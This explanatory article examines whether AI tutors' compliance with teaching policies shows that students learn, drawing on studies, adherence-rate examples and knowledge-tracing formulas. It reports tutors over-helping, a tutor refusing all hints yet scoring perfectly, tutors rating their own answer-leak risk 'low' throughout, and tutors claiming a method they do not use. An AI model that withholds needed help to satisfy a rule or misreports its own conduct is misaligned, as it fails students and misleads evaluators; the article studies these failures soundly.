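# Whether AI tutors follow their teaching policies and whether students learn: what compliance measures show and what they leave out

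## Two questions about an AI tutor: does it follow its policy, and do students learn?

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a student work through problems, usually in typed conversation. Earlier tutors, which researchers call intelligent tutoring systems, used rules and hints that people wrote by hand for each subject. Most new tutors use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can reply fluently to almost anything a student types. Without further instructions, such a model tends to give the answer, so designers and teachers add a tutoring policy, a stated rule or strategy for what the tutor should do in a given situation. Examples are "Ask for an attempt before giving a hint" and "Keep the tasks at the right difficulty."

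Evaluators can check whether an AI tutor follows its teaching policy, or whether students can do more without the tutor than they could before. A score for the first is a compliance measure, whether or not the student learns. Compliance is much easier to check because it requires only a transcript, not a student test, so it is tempting to use compliance results in place of learning results.

### One exchange, four things to measure

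*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange from an introductory chemistry course at an American university. The problem asks how many atoms of the heavier isotope are in a 1.7516 g sample of cobalt that mixes two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. The isotopes have masses of 58.9332 and 59.9338 units, and the sample has an apparent mass of 58.9901. The tutor asked how the isotope masses relate to the mass of the sample, and the student guessed that the sample's mass was "greater than the both of them". This is wrong because the apparent mass is a weighted average, so it has to lie between the two isotope masses.

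The researchers later gave this moment to a language model and told it only to respond as a tutor. The model marked the step as wrong and laid out the whole procedure: an equation for the fraction of the heavier isotope, then the conversion from grams to atoms.

That reply gets full marks under the rule "attempt before hint", because the student made an attempt before the tutor helped. The real student never saw the reply, so what follows is hypothetical, but it is plausible. The student solves the equation 58.9901 = 58.9332(1 − *x*) + 59.9338*x*, finds that *x* is about 0.057, multiplies through and enters roughly 1.0 × 10²¹ atoms, which is correct. The next problem gives the average mass of chlorine and the masses of its two isotopes, and asks for their proportions. Without the tutor, the student cannot set up the equation, having never worked out why an average must fall between the two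 masses.

A researcher could have recorded four things here. The tutor followed the rule. With help, the student performed excellently, getting the right answer to a hard problem. Later, without help, the student failed the chlorine problem. Nobody measured the fourth, retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, and transfer as the ability to apply them in situations beyond the original instruction. To test retention, a researcher might give this student another isotope problem a month later, and to test transfer, a problem about mixing two salt solutions, which uses the same weighted average in an unfamiliar setting.

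Psychologists distinguished helped performance from learning long before AI tutors existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "learning" only for long-term retention or transfer, and "performance" for what an observer can measure during instruction. It concludes that performance is often an unreliable index of learning. Performance can improve without learning, and the early experiments on animals and motor skills that the paper credits with prompting the distinction also found learning where performance had not visibly changed. An unaided test immediately after a session falls somewhere in between, since the help has gone but no time has passed. Most research on tutors counts improvement on such a test as a learning gain, meaning an increase in what students can do without the tutor, ideally compared with a control group.

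With AI, the gap between how well students do in practice and how much they learn can be wide. *Pedagogy-driven Evaluation of Generative AI-powered Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) cites a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those who practised with GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems but then scored 17% lower on tests without it. The tool would have looked successful if only the practice sessions had been measured.

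### Where the policy sits

Developers can build a teaching policy into a language-model tutor in several ways, and what a compliance score means depends on which they use. According to *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026), most conversational tutors rely on the underlying model's default behaviour and a well-written prompt, and sometimes on fine-tuning.

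The chemistry tutor that Ahtisham and colleagues studied relies entirely on a prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation begins. The prompt tells the model to act as a problem-solving coach and gives it four scripted questions with their correct answers. It forbids the model from solving the problem, limits it to one question at a time and three sentences per reply, and asks for "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after a wrong answer. A teacher can read the prompt and change it in a minute. But nothing guarantees that the model will follow it, and a phrase like "increasingly specific" leaves the pace of the hints up to the model.

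Fine-tuning is further training that alters the model itself. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward. The tutor converses with a simulated student, which is another language model, and receives a reward based on how far the student's score rises between a pre-test and a post-test. Individual turns receive no reward. Training does not alter the student's model, so its "knowledge" at any point is whatever the conversation so far enables it to do. Researchers in this field use the word "policy" for the tutor's whole way of choosing a reply, whether or not it is written down. A tutor trained this way may well learn to wait for an attempt before it gives a hint, but nobody can check its compliance with that rule until someone states it.

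In the strictest arrangement, ordinary code decides what the tutor does, and the language model only words the decision. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes such a system. Its student model estimates the probability that the student has mastered each skill, and the code updates this estimate after every attempt. Several modules then propose actions, such as a hint, encouragement or a new problem, and a fixed order of priority determines which one the system chooses. If the student has made no attempts, one module issues the command DENY_HINT, which cancels any proposed hint. If the probability of mastery is above 0.95 and no rule prevents it, the system moves on to the next problem. The language model receives the decision after these steps, with instructions to express it without changing it.

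The model's wording might still reveal a clue, but the decision itself cannot break the rule. Near-perfect adherence is therefore expected, and finding it mainly confirms that the code runs as written. It does not show whether waiting for an attempt was right for this student at this moment.

### Too much help and too little

Most tutoring policies are based on scaffolding, temporary support that lets a student do something just out of reach and that the tutor withdraws as the student learns to manage alone. Psychologists use the term "zone of proximal development" for the tasks a student can do with support but not yet without it. Vanacore and colleagues report that expert human tutors often begin with cues so slight that they barely refer to the content ("what else?"), which leaves most of the thinking to the student. When the student is stuck, the tutors take over only the parts of the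 problem that are beyond the student. Good scaffolding therefore gives more specific help after a failure and less after a success.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) places tutor replies on a continuum of help, from those with little substance to those that solve the student's task outright. A tutor over-scaffolds when it gives more help than the student needs, doing the thinking for them.

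In 2007, the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the problem of how much help to give students the "assistance dilemma". Telling students things makes them faster and more accurate, but holding back makes them produce their own solutions and recall what they already know, which tends to teach them more if they are able to do it. Giving too much or too little help does harm, and the right amount varies between students and from minute to minute.

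Current language models tend to help too much. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play the student on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, while four larger models played the teacher. Each teacher read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. On average, the teachers interrupted in 90% of episodes, after seeing 18% of the reasoning. Two of them interrupted on 98% and 100% of the problems that the student would have solved anyway. People who played the teacher on some of the brain teasers interrupted later and less often, and were more likely to offer a hint than a complete solution. The models' interruptions raised the student's accuracy on the problem at hand by a net 20 percentage points, but did not reliably help on new problems that required the same skill. The study is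 strong evidence of how models behave when asked to help, but much weaker evidence about learning, because the student was itself a language model.

A policy against giving answers can lead a tutor to give too little help. Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 recorded moments at which a chemistry student was stuck and had a model reply to each, with one extra instruction to guide the student toward the solution without giving the answer. The model asked a follow-up question every time and never gave even a partial hint. When one student thought an average could exceed both of the masses being averaged, it replied with two more questions about fractions. The course's own tutor, which had a long prompt, told the same student that the sample's mass is a weighted average and so falls between the two values, then asked how the student could use this to find the proportions.

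The three replies to this mistake are the full procedure, two more questions, and the missing idea followed by a question. All three came after an attempt, so they satisfy the rule "attempt before hint" equally well, although they differ in nearly everything a teacher would care about. A rule against giving the answer would flag the full procedure, but it would not distinguish a tutor that only asks questions from one that repairs the misunderstanding. The comparison does not show which reply would have best prepared the student for the chlorine problem, because the researchers coded what each tutor did at these moments and no student responded to the two alternatives.

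### The size of an effect

When researchers do test students, they usually report the result as an effect size in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing by it puts tests with different scales on a common footing:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score in the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

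If the control group averages 60 points and the tutored group averages 63, with a standard deviation of 15, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2.

Real effects are often smaller. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly assigned students used the practice platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The gain in mathematics was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd.

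A three-point gain produces a larger effect size among students with similar scores than in a mixed group, because the gain is divided by the spread of scores. Tests that closely match the practised material also tend to show larger effects than broad tests. Two effect sizes are therefore comparable only when the tests, students and control conditions are similar.

### What 88 studies measured

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of language-model tutors, mainly from 2022 to August 2026, by the strongest claim about learners that each study supports. Their scale has five levels, and the third column below applies each level to the cobalt problem.

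| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | What it might be for the cobalt problem | Studies that stop here | Studies that get at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or a response works | The tutor recognises that the guess is wrong | 12 | 88 (100%) |
| E2 | Teaching quality | Teachers rate the reply as good tutoring | 49 | 76 (86.4%) |
| E3 | Task or interaction behaviour | The student arrives at the right number of atoms | 17 | 27 (30.7%) |
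| E4 | Learning gains in real learners | The student does better on an unaided test | 9 | 10 (11.4%) |
| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention | The student can still do it a month later | 1 | 1 (1.1%) |

Compliance measures belong near the bottom of this ladder. For example, Adak and colleagues place Kadir's rule-governed tutor at E2. Several studies reach E3 with simulated students, and E4 is the first level that requires human ones.

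Of the 62 studies whose tutor had an explicit teaching policy, ten measured human learning. The other 52 provide no direct evidence on whether people learned from the tutor's policy. No study in the collection outside these 62 measured human learning.

Adak and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as failure rates. Many of the 88 papers present ways to estimate a student's knowledge, score tutors or simulate learners, without claiming to show that anyone learned. The levels also rank claims rather than the quality of the work, so a careful E2 study can be better research than a sloppy E4 one. The collection is not a random sample of the field, and the coders marked doubtful cases as absent, which may have lowered some counts.

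A study on a high rung may still find no benefit to learning. One E4 study found that students using a tutor called Ruffle&Riley were more engaged than students who simply read, but learned no more in the short term. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), the only E5 study, randomised more than 6,000 middle-school students and tested them about a week after practice. For some students, the software enforced a mastery rule that required three correct answers in a row before moving on. The rule raised the share of students who reached three in a row in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but on its own it did not clearly improve test results.

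## How compliance is scored: rule checks, adherence rates and challenge alignment

The rule "Ask for an attempt before giving a hint" is clear to a teacher but not specific enough to score a transcript. An evaluator also needs a trigger (the situation where the rule applies), an action the tutor must or must not take in that situation, and a way to check what the tutor did. For this rule, the trigger might be "the student asks for help and has entered no answer to this problem", and the forbidden action is giving a hint.

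Evaluators can disagree about what counts as an attempt or a hint. One might count "I don't know" or a number typed at random as an attempt, while another might not. Some evaluators may read "How does the average compare with the two masses?" as a hint, and others as an ordinary question. Two careful people who believe they are applying the same rule can therefore score the same transcript differently.

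Code, a human reader or a second language model can do the check. Code is fast and consistent, but it can check only things that have a definite form in the record. The table shows how this applies to the two example policies from the start and to two instructions from the chemistry tutor's prompt.

| Policy | Trigger | Required or forbidden action | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an attempt before giving a hint | The student asks for help without having entered an answer | No hint | Code counts the attempts; a person or model decides whether the reply contains a hint |
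| Ask one question at a time | Every reply | No more than one question | Code, roughly, by counting question marks |
| Give increasingly specific hints | Another wrong answer on the same step | A more specific hint than the last one | A person or model compares the two hints |
| Keep the tasks at the right difficulty | Every choice of a new task | A task in the target range | Code, if a student model predicts how the student will do |

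### What code can check

Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *ExplainRoute*, built a programming tutor around rules that code can check. The tutor receives a line of Java and a student's explanation of it. It may reply with an open request to explain the line again, or with one pointed question about whatever the explanation lacks, but it may not explain the line itself. Each reply takes the form of a record with separate fields for the tutor's diagnosis, its question, its answer, the code it quotes and a few other items. The researchers set three invariants, conditions that must hold for every reply:

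- Any code that the tutor quotes must appear word for word in the line it received.
- The answer field must be empty, except in a comparison version that the researchers told to answer directly.
- The reply may put at most one question to the student.

They tested five versions of the tutor on 443 recorded explanations. The four versions that had to withhold the answer passed the structural check, which covers the answer field and the format of the record, 100% of the time. One of the four never saw the student's explanation. A model judge gave that version's replies 2.82 out of 5 for quality, against 4.60 for a version that made the same kind of open request after reading the explanation. Three teaching assistants who rated a smaller sample scored the version that hadn't seen the explanation higher than the judge did, but they also ranked it last.

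Another version of the tutor first diagnosed the explanation and then chose between the two kinds of reply. Experts had earlier scored how closely each student's explanation matched the experts' own, and the researchers treated the 265 explanations with low scores as incorrect. The tutor labelled only 26 of these "incorrect" and 109 "adequate". All of its replies passed the check, because the code tests whether a diagnosis is present and has an allowed value, not whether it is accurate.

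A question can also give away the answer. For the line `int maxValue=values[0];`, the tutor asked why the program starts with the first element. Suppose it had asked, "Does this line store the first element so that the loop can compare the others with it?" That question contains the explanation, but it would still pass because it is a single question and the answer field is empty. The record includes a field for the risk of leaking the answer, but the tutor fills it in itself, and the diagnosing version wrote "low" every time. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that wording can reveal an answer, and they do not claim that students learned.

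### Tutors that profess a method without using it

*PedRAG* (Nkambou, Nfor and Kengne, 2026) uses the term "behavioral hallucination" for cases where a tutor claims to follow a teaching theory but does something else. This can happen without any factual error. In one example, a student asked what 7 times 8 is. The model had been instructed to use the Socratic method, which draws ideas out of students through questions. It replied "7 times 8 is 56, but let's understand why…", which sounds Socratic but leaves the student nothing to work out.

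Their remedy is a system that turns texts about a theory into explicit rules. A language model processed about 85 pages on the Socratic method and extracted 12 variables to track (such as the number of errors), 31 teaching actions and 47 rules that link conditions to actions. After each student message, the system updates the variables, finds a rule whose condition holds and adds the chosen action to the tutor's instructions for its next reply. Because each rule specifies a condition and an action, an evaluator could check directly whether the tutor followed it.

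In the PedRAG evaluation, a language model judged whether each tutor reply violated any core principle of the Socratic method, and the violation rate is the share of replies that did. Across 144 sessions with simulated students, the average rate was 33.9% for a baseline tutor, 20.7% for a tutor with a Socratic prompt and 11.1% for PedRAG. The same language model served as both tutor and judge, which weakens the result.

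The score measures how closely a tutor follows a teaching theory, which may be wrong for a particular moment. When an unsure student asked, "Am I doing this right?", the judge counted "Yes, that's correct!" as a critical violation. About 40% of PedRAG's remaining violations occurred when a frustrated student needed direct support but the system's rules selected another Socratic question. The tutor was following its own rules in those cases, so a check against the 47 rules would have passed it. Nkambou and colleagues accept that following the method strictly may be worse teaching for a frustrated student.

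### One tutor, three adherence rates

Suppose an evaluator has ten sessions with 100 tutor turns in total. On 20 occasions, a student asks for a hint before making an attempt. The tutor wrongly gives one on five of these occasions, each in a different session.

| Unit | Free of violations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor turn | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Occasion on which the rule applied | 15 of 20 | 75% |
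| Session | 5 of 10 | 50% |

All three figures are arithmetically correct. Policy adherence, meaning how often the tutor followed the rule when it applied, is 75%. The 95% includes 80 turns on which the tutor could not have broken the rule. If the tutor added another 100 turns of encouragement and made the same five mistakes, its per-turn score would rise to 97.5%.

When a rule applies to every reply, each turn is an occasion to follow or break it. A violation rate per reply is therefore reasonable for PedRAG, whose judge checks every reply against the Socratic principles.

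The score per session depends on how the violations cluster. If all five had fallen in a single session, it would be 90%. It also depends on how long the sessions are, because the rule applies more often in longer ones. If a tutor follows the rule 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, it has a 56% chance of completing a session without a violation when the rule applies twice (0.75²), but only about a 6% chance when it applies ten times (0.75¹⁰). A school that wants to know how many of its students will have a session in which the tutor breaks the rule still needs the score per session.

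Evaluators also have to decide how to treat replies that fail for technical reasons. In the *ExplainRoute* test, the version meant to answer directly left out the answer field in six of 443 replies. Gai and colleagues counted these as failures and reported a score of 98.65%, which would have been 100% if they had excluded them.

A subtler error arises when the tutor's own software decides whether the rule applied. In the example, suppose the software recognised only 15 of the 20 hint requests, and the five it missed were the five on which the tutor broke the rule. This is plausible, because a tutor that fails to detect a request is unlikely to apply the rule to it. The log would then record 15 successes on 15 occasions, a score of 100%. Somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts without relying on the tutor's labels to find the other five.

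### Perfect scores for never helping

A tutor that never gives hints scores 100% on "attempt before hint", whichever denominator the evaluator picks. It would refuse all 20 students who had made no attempt, as the rule requires, but it would also refuse a student who had tried four times and was close to giving up. Compliance is empty when a tutor satisfies a restriction by never doing what it restricts.

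Some compliance scores measure the share of a tutor's hints that followed an attempt by the student. If the tutor gave no hints, the share is zero divided by zero, and software that records this as 100% would put that tutor at the top. As a partial remedy, evaluators should leave the score undefined. *ParaStudent* (2025) does the same when it measures how much of the tutor feedback a student took up was then applied correctly, leaving the rate undefined if the student took up none.

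A better remedy is to add a rule that requires help. Suppose the ten sessions also contain 15 requests from students who had already made an attempt, and the policy requires the tutor to give them a hint. The tutor that never helps now scores 20 out of 20 on the prohibition and 0 out of 15 on the obligation. The evaluator should report these scores separately, because combining them gives 20 out of 35, or 57%, which might look like mediocre tutoring and hide the problem again.

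### StratL: following a plan for productive failure

Empty compliance occurred in a real evaluation reported in *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring* (Puech, Macina and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a tutor that follows Productive Failure, a teaching design in which students try several approaches to an open-ended problem, usually without finding the best one, before anyone teaches them the method. They cite a meta-analysis that found Productive Failure had an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations over traditional teaching.

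Language models tend to do the opposite, so the team wrote an algorithm, StratL, to control GPT-4o. After each student message, a language model labels the state of the conversation, for example that the student has made a computational mistake or has asked for the solution. A graph designed by learning scientists then determines the tutor's next aims from these labels and its previous aims. StratL adds a short text for each aim to the prompt, and GPT-4o writes the reply.

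The team measured fidelity to the plan in two ways. For the "PF Score", they listed the crucial reasoning steps in each problem and gave the tutor a point for every step the student found without the tutor revealing it or hinting directly at it. They also counted the different ways the student represented the problem or tried to solve it. This count works only for problems that allow several approaches, so it suited only one of their two problems, which asks students to invent a measure of how consistent football players are. The other is about allocating voting seats fairly among states.

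They first tried four versions of the tutor on simulated students, with three conversations per problem for each version.

| Version | Approaches per student (football) | PF Score (football) | PF Score (seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratL | 2.34 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary tutoring prompt | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Always asks for the next step | 1.34 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Language model chooses the aims | 1.34 | 3.67 | 3.11 |

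The version that only asked for the next step got the top PF Score on the football problem and tied for the top on the other. Puech and colleagues attribute its high score to how they defined the measure, since a tutor that never gives hints never loses points for giving them. The count of approaches showed that students using this version produced little more than one approach each. Judged by the PF Score alone, it would have seemed to follow Productive Failure most faithfully.

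The team then ran a field test with 17 ninth-grade students at a school in Singapore. They randomly assigned each student to StratL or the ordinary prompt and to one of the two problems, gave them 15 minutes with the tutor, and scored the conversations by hand. On the football problem, students with StratL produced 2.6 approaches on average, while those with the ordinary prompt produced no more than one (*p* = 0.05). StratL's PF Score was higher on both problems, but the difference was statistically significant only on the football problem (*p* = 0.046), which compared five students with four. Those five rated StratL's helpfulness at 1.2 out of 3, and the other four rated the ordinary tutor at 2.0. The researchers expected a lower rating for StratL, because a tutor that follows this plan leaves students stuck for longer.

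In the field test, students using StratL found more of the steps themselves and, on one problem, tried more approaches, but the test did not measure learning. Earlier research found that the number of approaches students try is among the best predictors of how much they learn from Productive Failure, which makes it a more promising surrogate measure than most compliance scores. However, the 0.87 figure is for the whole design, including the lesson that follows the struggle, while the field test covered only 15 minutes of struggle.

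One student complained that "The AI keeps on asking me to check my answer although it was correct". The researchers trace such behaviour to errors in the step that labels the conversation. Measured against the first author's own labels, that step had an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 means no missed or false labels. A tutor can therefore follow a sound rule exactly but at the wrong time, because the software mislabelled the conversation.

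### What counts as the right level of challenge

An instruction like "Keep the tasks at the right difficulty" is harder to test than a rule about hints, because somebody has to define the right difficulty. Challenge alignment is how closely the difficulty or support a tutor chose matches the level its policy prescribes for the student's estimated state. Evaluators have no single standard way to measure it. Some define a target range for the student's predicted chance of success, some ask teachers what the situation called for, and some infer the difficulty from how the student behaved.

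Other definitions are in use. *PEARL* (2026) uses a model judge to assess whether a tutor adjusts the difficulty of its questions to the student's responses and ability, as part of a broader score for adaptivity. *Into the Zone*, a conference poster, proposes "time to first fail" as a measure of how quickly a system finds a student's best level of challenge. A tutor could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

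### A target band of predicted success

A target band needs a student model that predicts how likely the student is to succeed. The classic one is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which goes back to *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994). It assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and keeps a running probability of mastery, *L*. It also uses a slip rate *S*, the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly, and a guess rate *G*, the chance that a student who has not mastered it answers correctly.

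There are two ways to get an answer right: to know the skill and not slip, or to lack it and guess. The predicted chance of success adds them up:

P(correct) = *L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*

Once the student has answered, the model revises *L* with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The revised value, *L*′, is the share of that kind of answer that the model expects from students who have mastered the skill:

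after a correct answer: *L*′ = *L*(1 − *S*) ÷ [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]

after a wrong answer: *L*′ = *LS* ÷ [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)]

The student may also have learned the skill from the practice itself, which happens with probability *T*:

next *L* = *L*′ + (1 − *L*′)*T*

Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give these equations in a slightly more general form that also lets students forget.

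Whether a task is marked as aligned depends on the tutor's student model as well as on the tutor's choice of task. Suppose the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate is 0.2, and the policy calls for tasks on which the student has a 0.6 to 0.8 chance of success. If the student model estimates mastery at 0.5, the predicted chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the evaluator marks the task as too hard. But if 70% of students with this record have actually mastered the skill, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the same task is aligned.

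A single answer, even a lucky guess or careless slip, can also decide whether the next task counts as aligned. If the student with an estimate of 0.5 answers correctly, *L*′ is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next *L* is 0.84 and the next predicted chance of success is 0.79, near the top of the band. After a wrong answer, *L*′ is 0.11, the next *L* is 0.20 and the predicted chance of success is 0.34.

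The guess and slip rates matter as much as the estimate of mastery. Raising the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.3 in the original example lifts the prediction from 0.55 to 0.60, just inside the band. Researchers can fit these rates to student data, but Pradhan and colleagues warn that several sets of values may fit the same data equally well. For instance, an initial mastery of 0.5 with a guess rate of 0.2 and an initial mastery of 0.3 with a guess rate of 0.4 both predict 55% correct answers on the first problem. If the slip and learning rates are the same, both also predict the same average success on every later problem, so researchers cannot tell from average scores whether 50% or 30% of the students started with the skill.

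The cut-off for mastery is also a choice. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates students, treats a skill as mastered once the probability reaches 0.7, whereas Kadir's rule-governed tutor requires it to exceed 0.95. A student at 0.8 would therefore count as having mastered the skill only under *BEAGLE*'s cut-off.

A more basic weakness of the standard version for judging difficulty is that, as *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) points out, it predicts the same chance of success on every item that involves the same skill. If a tutor chooses between an easy fractions problem and a very hard one, the model gives both the same number, so either both count as aligned or neither does. An extension from 2011 solves this by giving each item its own guess and slip rates, but only where enough students have answered each item. That condition isn't met when a language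 model makes up a new problem for each student.

The evaluator should also avoid scoring a tutor with the same student model that the tutor used to choose its tasks. A tutor that always picks tasks with a predicted success rate of 60% to 80% will be perfectly aligned by its own predictions, even if they are badly wrong. A fairer check is whether students got 60% to 80% of those tasks right.

### A level that teachers judge right

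For the TutorMoments test, Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, asked experienced mathematics teachers to read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and find moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or more demanding. When a student needs support, a tutor is aligned if it gives support without overdoing it. If the student needs more challenge instead, the tutor must make the work more demanding without over-scaffolding, for instance by asking the student to explain a correct answer. Language models given only a brief instruction to tutor well often missed the moments that called for more challenge.

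This definition includes things that a probability leaves out, such as a right answer with muddled reasoning behind it. It also guards against a tutor complying by only ever giving support, because such a tutor fails at every moment that calls for challenge. Its weakness is that teachers often disagree about what a moment calls for. Where more than one teacher judged whether a moment was suitable for support, all of them agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for more challenge. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and dropped ties. A tutor that departs from the majority at a disputed moment may therefore be doing what a good teacher in the minority would have done.

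### Difficulty inferred from the student's behaviour

In a conversation class, the teacher makes up exercises on the spot, so there are no past answers from which to estimate their difficulty. In *Measuring Optimal Challenge*, Shu, Wang and Hardy (2026) instead use the sequence of the student's attempts, errors and signs of confusion, together with the tutor's help, to classify each exercise as under-challenging, optimally challenging or over-challenging. They applied the method to 1,566 exercises from recorded online chats between teachers and learners of English. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

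Shu and colleagues also found that the sequence of challenge labels up to a given point in a session predicts success on the exercises that follow. They combined these predictions into an estimate of how much a student's ability changed during the session. Students improved less, by this estimate, in sessions with more over-challenging exercises, and optimally challenging exercises were associated with more improvement than under-challenging ones. The estimate comes closer to measuring learning than most compliance measures do, but these findings are correlations within sessions where the teacher was present throughout. The estimate is also calculated from predictions that use the challenge labels, so some of the association may result from the method itself.

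The method can be used to audit a tutor but not to choose the next exercise, because the label exists only once the student has worked through it. The label can also disagree with a target band. If the student with a predicted success of 0.55 solves the problem at once, without an error or a hint, the problem was too hard according to the band but probably too easy judging by the student's behaviour. A teacher reading the transcript might well say that the student needed a harder problem.

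## The argument from compliance to learning, and where it can fail

A school that reads "this tutor follows its teaching policy 95% of the time" usually wants to know whether its students will learn. The argument from that score to learning has several steps, and each can fail. Some policies don't need this argument because following them is itself the goal.

### Policies as ends and as means

A tutor should not show a child unsafe content, reveal to one student what another typed, or explain things less carefully to students who write in a dialect. A tutor that does any of these things has failed its students even if their test scores rise. Compliance with such rules is a goal in itself, so an evaluator doesn't need to ask whether they improve learning, but still has to check that the measure is accurate and that the tutor behaves the same way in real use.

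The rule "Ask for an attempt before giving a hint" is only a means to learning, and hardly anyone would keep it if students turned out to learn less under it. Some rules are a means to learning but also protect something that matters in itself. For example, a tutor that refuses to write a student's essay protects honest grading and is also supposed to make the student practise writing. Its compliance score is enough to show whether it protects honest grading, but not whether the student practises.

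The word "safety" can blur the difference between following a teaching policy and helping students learn. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main danger from AI tutors is "the quiet erosion of learning" rather than toxic content, and its safety benchmark covers both. In one example, a student working on 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2. A tutor that replies "No, x = 5" and writes out the derivation counts as unsafe, while a safe tutor would have the student substitute 2 and check. The second reply is probably better for most students, but the benchmark does not measure learning, so the harm from the first reply is a prediction from earlier research. Toxic content, by contrast, is a failure regardless of how students do on a later test.

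### Five premises

For a policy that is a means to learning, the argument from compliance to learning has five premises:

1. The policy is right for these students.
2. The measure captures the policy.
3. The tutor complies in real use.
4. Students take up the help.
5. Taking up the help produces learning that lasts.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵). At 80% each, the figure is 33%. Students may still learn if a premise is false, but then the compliance score is no longer the reason to expect it.

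A policy that suits most students can be wrong for the ones using the tutor. A beginner with no idea how to start may learn more from a worked solution than from a request for an attempt. Researchers also have not settled on a list of good teaching practices. Maurya and Kochmar point to one scheme with 3 teaching qualities, another with 28 strategies and a third with 30. The best reply to these objections is that many policies already have evidence behind them. If trials have shown that a teaching method works, the evaluator of a new tutor need only show that the tutor delivers it. This is reasonable if the trials involved similar students and the tutor delivers the whole method, unlike StratL, which covered only the struggle phase of Productive Failure.

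A measure can also miss the policy it is supposed to capture. Maurya and Kochmar describe an extreme case in which automatic metrics that compare the text of a tutor's reply with a reference or with the conversation can give a high score to a generic reply like "Hello" or "teacher". Rule checks are much easier to inspect. Anyone can read the rule, look at the replies that passed and repair the check, for instance by also requiring the tutor to help. Such repairs do less for rules that call for judgment, such as giving increasingly specific hints.

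A tutor that complies in a short test may stop complying in a long session. Across the 11 models that Hazra and colleagues tested, the average rate of pedagogical failures was 17.7% in single exchanges and 77.8% in longer conversations. They wrote the longer conversations so that the student pushed the tutor step by step towards bad teaching, so these were more like a stress test than an ordinary lesson. However, tutors can also drift without this pressure. Adak and colleagues cite a study of Spanish tutoring in which models instructed to keep to a student's language level moved away from it over long interactions. The strongest reply from defenders of compliance measures is that a developer with access to the logs can run the same check on real sessions every week without testing students.

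Students don't benefit from help they ignore, even when the tutor follows its policy. They can type "idk" until the tutor gives more away, copy the last hint into the answer box, or never open the tutor, in which case it breaks no rules. Low use is a practical concern, since Adak and colleagues note that long-term access to Khanmigo did not automatically lead to substantial tutoring conversations. A good policy can encourage uptake, as "attempt before hint" does by making help depend on some effort, and researchers can use logs to check whether students act on the help they receive. But uptake needs its own measure, because the compliance score does not include it.

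Finally, students may use help well and still learn no more. *Help Helps, but only so Much*, by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, discusses the Help Tutor, which gave students immediate feedback on how they sought help while they worked with an intelligent tutoring system. In a classroom study, the students came to use help more deliberately but did not learn the subject better.

Defenders can reasonably reply to this last problem that compliance with a well-supported policy may predict lasting learning better than the number of problems students solve with help. Holding back help can slow students down in practice but teach them more. The reply depends on the evidence for the policy and on whether these students can manage with less help.

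### Testing the doubtful steps first

This way of laying out the argument follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane's approach to test validity. The evaluator states the claims that an interpretation or use of a score depends on, then looks for evidence on each. Kane groups the claims into four inferences. For an AI tutor, they run from transcripts to a score, from that score to how the tutor would perform in similar sessions, from that performance to what happens in real use, and from there to a decision, such as whether a school should adopt the tutor.

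*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions in an argument. If ordinary code enforces "attempt before hint", checking another thousand transcripts for compliance adds very little. The doubtful assumptions are that students use the hints and learn from them. If the rule is only written in the tutor's prompt, evaluators may need to check transcripts for compliance first.

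Researchers rarely study every step from compliance to learning. Only 9 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded combine an estimate of what the student knows, an action that depends on that estimate, an explicit teaching policy and some outcome for the student or the task. Not all nine measure learning, because finishing a task counts as an outcome.

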